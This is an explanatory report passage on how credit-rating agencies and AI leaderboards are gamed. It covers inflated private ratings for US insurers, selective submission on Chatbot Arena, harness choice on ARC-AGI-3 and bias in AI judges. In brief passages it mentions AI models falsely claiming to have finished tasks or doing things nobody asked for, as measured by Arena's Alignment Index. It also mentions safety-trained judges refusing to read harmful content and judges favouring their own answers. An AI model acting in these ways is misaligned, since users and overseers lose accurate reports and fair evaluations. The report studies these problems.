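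Some less serious findings are more relevant to catering. Agencies must now record their reasons when a structured security's rating differs materially from the result of a model that was a substantial part of the rating process. Before the crisis, researchers had to infer such adjustments from the size of AAA tranches. In 2024 the staff found that a large agency and a medium-sized one had each failed to record these reasons. The medium-sized agency had also adjusted a factor beyond the range in its published method without giving a reason.

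The SEC examiners' findings don't show whether rating agencies' compliance is improving. The examiners choose files partly by risk, so the share of bad files they find can't be generalized to all ratings. The published reports also leave out the agencies' names, so investors can't use them to avoid the worst offenders. The International Institute of Law and Finance wants the SEC to publish the names.

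In September 2024, six rating agencies, including the big three, settled charges that they had failed to keep electronic messages about ratings. They paid about $49 million in penalties, including $20 million each from Moody's and S&P. The charges did not concern the quality of the ratings, so an agency that faithfully applied a lenient method would not have been penalized if it had kept its messages.

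### Whether ratings improved

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang (2015), compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act became law in July 2010. Afterwards, agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning speculative-grade ratings for companies that did not default within a year. Ratings should have become more accurate if the threat of lawsuits and penalties had made agencies more careful. Bond and share prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that investors learned less from them.

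Suppose a missed default costs an agency 10 times as much as a false warning. The agency should then issue a warning whenever it puts the chance of default above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If new penalties double the cost of a missed default, the threshold falls to 1 in 21, or about 5%. The agency then warns about more companies, and a smaller share of those companies default, even though its analysts know no more than before.

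Dimitrov and colleagues found stronger effects in industries where Fitch had a smaller share of the market. They took this as a sign that agencies were protecting their reputations, which are worth more where there is less competition. But the years after 2010 were a recovery with few defaults, which would have made cautious ratings look like false warnings. They controlled for economic conditions, but with only one crisis and one law to study, such controls can't rule out this explanation. Ramin Baghai, Henri Servaes and Ane Tamayo (2014) found that corporate ratings had already been getting stricter between 1985 and 2009, so Dodd-Frank may have reinforced an older trend.

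Ratings had failed worse in other markets than in corporate bonds. Sean Flynn and Andra Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings after the Fall*, studied commercial mortgage securities, a market that new agencies entered after the crisis. The newcomers gave higher ratings than the established agencies, which became more generous as the newcomers gained market share.

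## Private ratings for US life insurers

Dodd-Frank removed ratings from federal rules, but states regulate insurers and still let them hold less capital against highly rated investments. This gives insurers a reason to seek generous ratings, and since 2018 they have increasingly obtained them privately. For one class of securities, state regulators also tried hiring the evaluator themselves.

### How a rating sets an insurer's capital

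An insurer must hold capital in case some of its bonds default. The NAIC, the association of state insurance commissioners, coordinates the formula for how much capital is required. Since 2004, insurers have not had to send a bond to the analysts in the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office if a recognised agency already rates it. The NAIC converts the agency's rating into its own grade, called a designation. Each designation has a capital charge, which is a percentage of the bond's value in the insurer's accounts.

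Until 2021 there were six designations, and an AAA bond had the same capital charge as an A- bond. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this rewarded insurers for buying the riskiest bonds within each designation, since those paid more and needed no extra capital. The NAIC then expanded the scale to twenty designations. The table shows some of the charges, before an adjustment for how diversified the insurer's portfolio is.

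| Rating | Charge before the reform, % | Charge from the end of 2021, % |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| A- | 0.39 | 1.02 |
| BBB | 1.26 | about 1.5 |
| BB+ | 4.46 | 3.15 |
| BB- | 4.46 | 6.02 |

An insurer must now hold $3.15 million of capital against a $100 million bond rated BB+. If it can find an agency that rates the bond BBB, two notches higher, it must hold about $1.5 million.

### One modeller for mortgage securities

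The mass downgrades of mortgage securities in 2008 and 2009 threatened to raise insurers' capital requirements steeply, so the NAIC dropped agency ratings for these securities. It hired the bond manager PIMCO to estimate losses on residential mortgage securities for the 2009 accounts, and the asset manager BlackRock to do the same for commercial mortgage securities in 2010. Because the NAIC chose the modellers, sellers and insurers could not shop for a more favourable estimate.

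The charge now depended on how the estimate compared with the value in the insurer's accounts. Suppose a security is due to pay $100 and the modeller expects it to pay $70. If an insurer still values it at $100, the expected loss is $30 and the security gets the worst designation. If the insurer has already written it down to $68, no further loss is expected and the security gets the best designation, with a charge of 0.39%, or about 27 cents. Under the old rule, the charge on the same holding with a CCC rating would have been about $15.

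But capital is supposed to cover losses that are larger than expected. If the security pays only $50, the second insurer loses another $18 and has 27 cents of capital to cover it. This can happen even if $70 was an unbiased estimate.

Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi (2022) studied the change as the removal of capital requirements for a whole class of assets. Their main result, as Gschossmann and colleagues summarise it, is that insurers became more likely to keep mortgage securities after a downgrade, especially if they were short of capital. This had an advantage, because capital rules had earlier pushed insurers into selling downgraded corporate bonds at fire-sale prices. But it also left the weakest insurers holding more risk. The NAIC had ended rating shopping for these securities by choosing the evaluator itself, but the way it used the evaluator's estimates had weakened the standard.

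### Why insurers turned to private ratings

For most other debt, insurers could still choose among agencies. A private letter rating goes only to the issuer and selected investors, but it carries the same capital charge as a public rating. A Columbia Business School study, reported in the magazine Institutional Investor, found that life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to about 12% of their bond portfolios.

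Insurers say they use private ratings to keep information about their investments confidential. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, tested this explanation against the alternative that insurers wanted lower capital charges. The NAIC had disclosed its new charges in 2017, so each insurer could work out in advance whether it would gain or lose. An insurer that only wanted confidentiality would have had no reason to respond to the new charges. But among insurers with more than $1 billion of assets, those facing larger increases in their charges made more use of private ratings, starting in 2018. Smaller insurers showed no significant response.

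Gschossmann and colleagues reached a similar result with data on 772 insurers. They also separated private ratings from private sales, since many bonds have one without the other. Insurers hit harder by the reform bought more privately rated bonds, whether or not the bonds traded publicly, but showed no such shift towards privately sold bonds with public ratings, so the private ratings seem to have attracted them. The reform appeared to make these insurers' portfolios safer, but roughly half of that improvement disappeared once the researchers adjusted for inflated private ratings.

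Drexler and Polacek note that agencies paid by investors have usually been stricter than those paid by issuers, as Egan-Jones was in rating Enron. But this strictness depends on investors wanting to know the risk. An insurer that pays for a private rating may want a high one for the same reason an issuer does.

### Estimates of the inflation

In the Columbia study, Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi used the annual filings in which insurers list their bonds and mark the privately rated ones. They compared privately and publicly rated bonds with the same NAIC designation by how often insurers later wrote them down because they no longer expected to recover the full value.

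Insurers were about twice as likely to write down the privately rated bonds, although agencies downgraded those bonds less often. The researchers converted this difference into notches using the increase in write-downs from one public grade to the next. A private BBB was about as risky as a public BB+ or BB, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. Private ratings were therefore two to three notches too high. Fewer than 1% of privately rated bonds had a loss, but these were fairly good years for borrowers.

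Drexler and Polacek looked at defaults instead, counting a bond as defaulted if an insurer later reported it in the lowest designation, which covers debt rated CC or worse. Among investment-grade bonds that insurers bought between 2020 and 2024, 0.43% of the privately rated ones defaulted each year, compared with 0.09% of the publicly rated ones. Below investment grade, privately rated bonds defaulted slightly less often than publicly rated ones, at 0.80% compared with 0.87%.

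After controlling for maturity, seniority and other features, the study found that private ratings were associated with a default rate 0.5 percentage points higher, which it equates to one notch. This estimate was only weakly significant. In the safer half of the sample, rated BBB+ or better, the difference was 1.3 points, or three notches, and in the riskier half there was none. Only 64 privately rated issues defaulted, so a few more or fewer defaults could change these figures noticeably.

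Insurers also earned 1.26 percentage points more on privately rated bonds than on publicly rated bonds of the same grade. That is about the gap between A- and BBB- among public ratings, which again suggests inflation of three notches. But Drexler and Polacek estimate that up to 0.47 points of the premium compensates insurers for holding bonds that are hard to sell, so treating all of it as hidden default risk would overstate the inflation. The premium was 2.22 points for publicly sold corporate bonds but only 0.59 for privately placed ones, which were much more common among privately rated debt.

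Once the researchers controlled for yield, a private rating no longer predicted more defaults. Buyers apparently knew which bonds were riskier and demanded higher yields on them. It was mainly the regulator that took the ratings at face value. Investors in subprime securities before 2008 had relied on ratings much more than these buyers did.

Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds that the same company had issued in the same quarter, which rules out differences between borrowers. The privately rated bonds had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower, after controls for features such as collateral and maturity. Private lenders often negotiate other protections that the filings don't record, so some of the difference may be justified.

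### The NAIC's withdrawn comparison

In 2024 the NAIC published a study of 109 securities that its own analysts had graded and that later received private ratings. The private ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher, and the gap was larger for ratings from smaller agencies. The NAIC's analysts warned that relying on such ratings without adjustment could leave insurers with too little capital, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). After objections from the industry, the NAIC withdrew the study in May 2025 for "further editorial work", and it had not published a new version by June 2026.

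The 109 securities were not a random sample, because an insurer had a reason to seek another grade if it disliked the NAIC's. Suppose both graders are honest, their errors are independent with a standard deviation of one notch, and insurers switch only when the second grade is higher. The average gap among the securities that switch will then be 1.13 notches. A gap of 2.74 notches would require errors with a standard deviation of about 2.4 notches. Shopping among honest graders could therefore explain part of the gap, but the graders would have to disagree very widely for it to explain all of it.

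The Columbia study found the same pattern on a larger scale. When a bond moved from the NAIC's analysts to a private rating, its grade rose more than four times as often as it fell.

### The agencies' replies

Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), three executives at KBRA, published a reply to the Columbia study in June. KBRA has an interest in the dispute because it is one of the main sellers of private ratings and earns fees from both issuers and insurers, but some of the reply's objections are good.

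The study measured write-downs, which are accounting decisions and can come before a default or without one. It counted a write-down of one dollar the same as one of several million, so twice as many write-downs need not mean twice the losses. It also could not identify which agency had rated each bond. KBRA points out that the strongest results came from speculative-grade debt, about 10% of the privately rated total, whereas the study's estimate of missing capital lowered every private rating by two notches.

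The Chicago paper avoids the first objection by using defaults, and its results suggest that private ratings are too generous on average. But it found inflation only among the better-rated bonds, where KBRA considers the Columbia evidence weakest. There are too few defaults and write-downs for either paper to show reliably which grades are the most inflated.

KBRA also argues that the problem is small even if the study is right. The Columbia researchers estimated that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital. KBRA uses a figure of $4 billion, which is about 0.5% of the industry's $753 billion in capital. But privately rated debt is spread very unevenly across insurers. Gschossmann and colleagues found six insurers in 2024 with more than half of their bonds, by face value, in such debt, and an industry average is little help in judging whether those six have enough capital.

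Morningstar, which owns DBRS, called the Columbia paper's conclusions "severely flawed". Morningstar and KBRA both say they apply the same standards to private and public ratings. Egan-Jones declined to comment on the study.

In a white paper, the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) argues that regulators should base any reform on observed risk, because overly cautious rules could restrict useful investments without making insurers safer. That concern is fair, but low losses in good years are weak evidence of how investments would perform in a recession, as structured securities showed in 2008.

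### New agencies and weaker discipline

The three largest agencies contributed little to the growth of private ratings. They rated about 1,000 private securities in 2019 and about the same number in 2023, according to International Monetary Fund figures that Institutional Investor cites. Over the same period, the number rated by specialised agencies rose from about 2,000 to about 7,000. Most of the private ratings that life insurers use come from Egan-Jones, KBRA and DBRS.

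In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, warned that ratings of private loans held by US insurers may have been systematically inflated (Harris and Healy, 2025, *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*). The bank said a possible cause was that this rating work is concentrated among small agencies.

The inflation grew while newer and smaller agencies were winning business, so concentration in the wider ratings market can't explain it. The same thing happened in commercial mortgage securities after the crisis, and the theory of competition between agencies had predicted it. Secrecy makes the incentives worse, because leniency is unlikely to come to light when only a few investors see a rating and they benefit from its being high. Even if it did come to light, the agency might not lose much business, because a reputation for leniency could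 attract insurers.

The evidence about particular agencies is thinner. Gschossmann and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bonsall and others that found Egan-Jones's ratings more optimistically biased. In July 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the firm about reports that some 20 analysts had graded more than 3,000 private investments, or about 150 each. That would be a heavy load, but it wouldn't prove the ratings were wrong. The entry of new agencies is only part of the explanation, since insurers would have had much less use for generous ratings if their capital requirements had not depended on them.

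### Challenging a rating

The NAIC first asked for more information. Since 2022, insurers have had to submit a report from the rating agency explaining each private rating, and the NAIC has enforced this rule since the 2024 filings. A bond without a report gets a capital charge of 23.8%, as if it were rated CCC. Drexler and Polacek found that by 2025 the insurers hit hardest by the reform no longer used private ratings more than others, and they suggest that the reporting requirement helped. But total holdings of privately rated bonds kept growing, so the other insurers may have caught up.

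In August 2024 the NAIC also gave its analysts the power to challenge a rating. It planned for this power to take effect in January 2026 but has delayed it, according to KBRA's *Private Credit*. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes the procedure. The analysts put a suspicious rating under review and ask the insurers that hold the bond for documents, which can take 90 days. They then grade the bond themselves. If their grade differs from the agency's by at least three notches, they can ask a group of state regulators to disqualify the rating. The insurers and the agency can argue against disqualification.

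The three-notch threshold is high enough that most inflated ratings would probably survive a challenge, since the studies put the typical inflation at one to three notches. An agency that wanted to please its clients could stay two notches above what it expected the NAIC to find. If the regulators disqualify a rating, the insurer can still use another agency's rating of the same bond, if there is one. The NAIC expects to use the power only in "the most egregious circumstances".

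Even so, Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reported that the NAIC cited this power in September 2026, when it told Senator Warren that state regulators were keeping up with the market. That week Marc Rowan, chief executive of Apollo, which owns a large life insurer, raised a different concern, that states may be tempted to loosen their rules to attract insurers. This would let insurers shop for a regulator as well as a rating.

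### Testing the agencies themselves

The SEC still decides which rating agencies to recognize. On August 12, 2026, it refused Egan-Jones's application to rate two more classes of debt, government securities and asset-backed securities. The firm keeps its recognition for corporate debt, so insurers can still use its private ratings of company loans.

The NAIC is also preparing its own test for agencies, because it has had no requirement beyond SEC recognition. Under a draft it published for comment in May 2026, it would assess each agency's ratings using statistics and qualitative reviews, and it could eventually stop accepting an agency. Agencies it already accepts would keep their status provisionally for 36 months, according to the NAIC's answers to questions about the draft. After receiving about 90 pages of comments, the working group in charge ordered a revised version on August 12,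 the day of the SEC's decision.

The large agencies attacked the idea of comparing one agency's ratings with another's. Hilton (2026) reported in *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* that S&P warned such comparisons could encourage "herd behavior". The concern is reasonable, although S&P would naturally prefer not to have regulators grade it. If agencies lose business for disagreeing with one another, their errors will become more correlated, and the regulator will learn less from a second rating.

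Fitch would rather have the NAIC judge agencies by their record of defaults. This avoids the pressure to agree, but it is slow. At the default rates in the Chicago paper, an agency with 500 inflated investment-grade ratings would average about two defaults a year, and an agency with 500 accurate ones would average about one every two years. The first agency could easily have one default or none in a given year. Private credit also includes new kinds of debt with little default history. Bond yields are available much sooner, and in the Chicago paper they predicted defaults better than private ratings did. But the NAIC would have to allow for the extra yield on debt that is hard to sell.

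## Chatbot leaderboards and selective submission

Public rankings serve some of the same purposes for chatbots as credit ratings do for bonds. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company called LMArena, now Arena. Members of the public judge the models, but developers decide which ones to submit.

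Developers can't shop among leaderboards as easily as banks shopped among rating agencies, because one leaderboard matters much more than the others. But they can submit many versions of a model to it and publish only the best result. Different voters judge each version on different prompts, so each score has its own random error.

### From votes to a score

A visitor to the site types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models, A and B, side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name shouldn't influence it.

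A simple count of wins would penalize models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and sets the chance that model i beats model j at

π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Arena finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points on a scale like the one for chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%. The method can also rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the public's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

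The ranking became influential partly because multiple-choice tests had little to do with how people use chatbots. Companies choosing a model can run their own tests, but these are slow and expensive. Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) says that by April 2025 investors were using the scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* says the ranking influences funding, product launches and publicity. Arena has no equivalent of the regulatory licence that Partnoy described for rating agencies, so its influence must come from reputation and habit.

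### Private tests before a launch

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million battles (Arena's term for its paired comparisons) involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested several unreleased variants of a model at once under code names. Arena sent the scores privately to the company, which could withdraw the variants it didn't want to publish.

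The researchers counted these variants by collecting battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 to Meta, all from March, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10, the small company Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 variants on Arena's separate ranking for image tasks, for a total of 43. Models sometimes misidentify their makers, so the counts are approximate.

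Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models appear on Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome. They disclosed this, and used Cohere's access to run an experiment in which they submitted the same small model twice without telling Arena that the two were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

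### How much of the gain is luck

If 27 variants are equally good, the best score will on average be about two standard errors too high. The arithmetic is the same as for an issuer choosing among honest agencies. The standard error depends on the number of votes. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, ignoring ties, a model's share of wins has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. One point on Arena's scale corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points in that share, so the score has a standard error of about 6 points.

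The table shows the expected gain from publishing the best of 27 equal variants. The last column assumes that Arena keeps the old votes and adds 2,000 new ones after the model's release.

| Votes for each variant | Standard error, points | Excess in the best score, points | Excess after 2,000 new votes, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 22 | 7 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 13 | 8 |

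These gains are much smaller than the ones Singh and colleagues simulated, which their paper gives as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the true effect was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it would disappear as new votes came in. The calculation above gives 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is plausible.

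The two sides were partly measuring different things. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants means the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, over four times the error expected after 3,000 votes. Most of that gain must come from real differences in how much voters like the variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side on the simulation, argues that this part of the gain is harmless because helping a developer find its best model is "part of a benchmark's job".

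That is a good argument if the developer releases the variant voters liked and the voters' preferences reflect what buyers need, but either condition can fail. Willison pointed out that the Llama 4 model in the ranking was not the one Meta released, so buyers couldn't benefit from the choice. A developer might also pick the variant with the most pleasing style, even if another is more accurate. New votes would not correct this, because the new voters would probably have similar tastes.

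Arena was right that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. But the experiment showed that chance alone can move a model several places when many models have similar scores, so a reader who looks only at the rank will overestimate the difference between them.

### Training on Arena's prompts

Private testing also gives a developer data. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt users send to that model, and collects more by entering more variants. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%.

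Arena also showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, models from OpenAI and Google each appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. Arena said it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to improve the experience for users. It also objected that open models made up 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% the researchers reported. The figures differ mostly because the lower one covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' total to about 39%.

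One month's Arena prompts are useful for the next month's test because some of them recur. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain from training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with an AI model as the judge.

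| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model had learned the peculiarities of one test instead of improving in general. But MMLU is a weak check, because practice at answering chat prompts could make a model more useful without improving its multiple-choice scores. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters. ArenaHard's rankings had closely matched Arena's in the past, but they might not for models trained to do well on it. The experiment shows that a developer can train a model to score higher on this kind of test, but it did not measure how many Arena points that would gain.

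### What Arena accepted

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three per company at a time. Arena accepted neither proposal. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could do such testing. But it promised to "explicitly state" that providers could test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear.

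Arena did agree to mark retired models. The researchers had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. For companies that test more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena also agreed to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes.

The rules have since become stricter in some ways. Under Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of any model that Arena tested anonymously before release is preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes", a number the policy doesn't specify. The policy also directly addresses the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score published at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and if the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

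Companies may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't like. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants they tried. Buyers need that number to correct for luck, as bond investors did. Arena runs all the tests, so it could easily supply it.

### Who pays Arena

Visitors use Arena for free and vote without pay. In September 2025 the company began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Its annualized revenue grew from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million in June. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the June figure to this service. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January and $3.1 billion in October, when it raised another $200 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

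Arena's business model resembles issuer-pays, although its customers also include companies that buy AI models but don't develop them. The research firm Sacra reports that customers pay according to how many evaluations, battles and votes they use. Arena therefore earns more when developers test more, and a strict cap on variants could reduce its revenue.

None of this is evidence that paying customers get higher scores. The public casts the votes, and Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so raising one model's score would be harder for Arena than enlarging an AAA tranche was for a rating agency. If Arena did favor paying customers, it would more likely do so through its rules, such as how many private tests a company may run or how often its models appear.

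Arena has also begun to rank models on more than users' preferences. Its Alignment Index, released in October 2026, ranks them by how often they do things nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, but the companies it ranks are among its customers. Its neutrality will matter more if buyers start to treat the index as a safety certificate.

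### Choosing the test setup

A developer can also gain by choosing the test conditions. Arena's April 2026 policy let a company choose its model's system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), but the later policy does not mention this. The choice of test conditions has made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

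OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on this test in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored at best 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and manages its memory. ARC Prize labels results from the two versions separately:

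- **Standard harness.** Every company's model gets the same minimal interface and can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write.
- **Provider Adapter harness.** The model can use memory features that its developer designed, such as keeping its hidden reasoning between moves and summarizing older parts of a long session.

OpenAI had argued for an adapted setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. Changing these two settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

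OpenAI stood to gain from the change, but its argument was sound. The company trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them with that feature, so the adapted result is closer to what a customer gets. The features are general and don't encode solutions to the games. If the standard harness removes something a model was trained to rely on, it disadvantages that model more than others, even though every model gets the same interface.

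The standard result instead measures how models compare under identical conditions. ARC Prize added the new label after OpenAI's complaint, but this looks less like catering than the agencies' larger AAA tranches did, because ARC Prize kept the stricter result and published the two side by side.

Labels help only if people repeat them. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% was widely compared with an older model's score on the standard harness, and The Next Web later corrected its own earlier coverage in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard harness, OpenAI's models had gone from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

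### How soon an error shows

A lucky Arena score starts to fall as soon as new votes arrive, whereas an inflated bond rating may go unnoticed until a default years later. People also learned within weeks that the Llama 4 model Meta had released was different from the one in the ranking. But developers replace AI models quickly. ARC Prize listed results for GPT-6 on September 2, 2026 and for GPT-6.2 on November 17, 11 weeks later. A launch score can attract customers and investors before it is corrected, and the developer may have a new model to test by the time the score has settled.

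Errors in what voters prefer can last much longer. If people keep choosing confident but wrong answers, another million votes will make the score more precise but no more accurate. Finding these errors takes a different test, such as checking the answers against known facts.

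## AI models as judges of other models

Human votes are slow to collect, and voters can't easily check a long or technical answer. So developers and testing organizations often use one AI model to judge other models' answers.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model with written instructions. The tester gives it a question, an answer and a scoring guide, called a rubric. A rubric for medical answers might cover whether the answer is correct, complete on the important points and safe to follow. The judge then gives a score, such as 4 out of 5, or passes or fails the answer on each item. It can also compare two answers and pick the better one. Some testers add examples of good verdicts or instruct the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict.

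Most testers rely on a single judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies that used AI judges and found that only 18 combined several verdicts into one. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) describes single judges as common in public leaderboards and in companies' internal tests.

For training, developers often use a specialized judge called a reward model, which gives each answer a number.

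In safety work, a judge may check whether a model's output is harmful or insecure. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested judges on basic quality and security checks. The best judge scored about 96% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Models trained to avoid harmful content made poor judges of it because they sometimes refused to read it. Adding a second judge to check the first one's verdicts was largely ineffective.

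### How closely judges agree with people

The simplest check on a judge is how often its verdicts match those of people. This can be misleading. If experts pass 90% of answers, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

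Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that passes everything.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine companies in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 human comparisons of chatbot answers, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if people picked each answer equally often. The rest probably comes from ties, which the researchers left out of the raw agreement rate but apparently kept when they calculated kappa.

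The judges differed much more on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers. Kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge can predict people's preferences fairly well and still be poor at recognizing correct answers.

Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, nearly always gave the same verdict when they repeated a comparison, but the order of the answers strongly influenced them. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would have been close to 50%. Older judges also tended to prefer long answers, but Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this.

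Human experts are an imperfect standard too. In one medical study that Li and colleagues reviewed, an AI judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

### Which models serve as judges

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes an Intelligence Index that VentureBeat describes as closely watched by developers and business buyers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* names the judge for each of the index's nine tests. Adding up the weights gives these shares:

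| How the test is graded | Share of the index |
|---|---|
| Panel of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 15% |
| One OpenAI model | 30% |
| One OpenAI model together with automated tests | 15% |
| Automated tests or grading programs only | 40% |

AI judges affect 60% of the index. For 45% of the index, the only AI judge is a single OpenAI model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna. Artificial Analysis draws one model from the three-model panel for each verdict instead of having the panel vote. This spreads any bias among the three models but does not catch individual mistakes.

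These shares overstate how much depends on the judges' opinions. In two tests that make up 25% of the index, the OpenAI judge compares a model's answer with a known correct answer, which leaves it little discretion. The panel has more discretion because it decides which of two business reports has the better analysis or looks more professional.

Medical studies also tend to use judges from a few developers. OpenAI models served as judges in 67% of the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, Google's in 26% and Anthropic's in 20%. A smaller review, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), found GPT models in 36 of 49 studies, and 27 of those used no other family. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the most common judge in the larger review. These figures cover one field and lag behind current practice, but they suggest that many researchers pick the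 same well-known judge.

This could change quickly, because switching judges takes little more than a new line of code. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) examines whether decision models, a new category, could replace general-purpose judges. One public catalog already lists dozens of decision models from different providers.

### Judges made by competitors

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make the leading AI judges and also sell the models being judged, whereas Moody's does not compete with the companies whose bonds it rates. Fitch was fined in the EU partly for rating companies linked to one of its shareholders, but in AI testing it is normal for a company's model to grade that company's other models. OpenAI offers an automated grading service for *GDPval*, its own benchmark of professional tasks.

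A developer whose model judges other models has a weaker financial incentive to skew the results than a rating agency does. The tester chooses the judge, writes its instructions and can hide which model wrote each answer. The tester pays the judge's developer the same price whatever the verdict. An agency could please an important client by adjusting one rating, whereas a developer that wanted to favor its own models would have to train the bias into a product it sells to everyone. Unintended bias is the more likely problem, and researchers have looked for it in several ways.

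### Whether judges favor their own answers

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) had models judge news summaries, some of which the models had written themselves. Models that were better at recognizing their own summaries also favored them more. This became the best-known evidence of self-preference, but a good model may favor its own answers because they are better.

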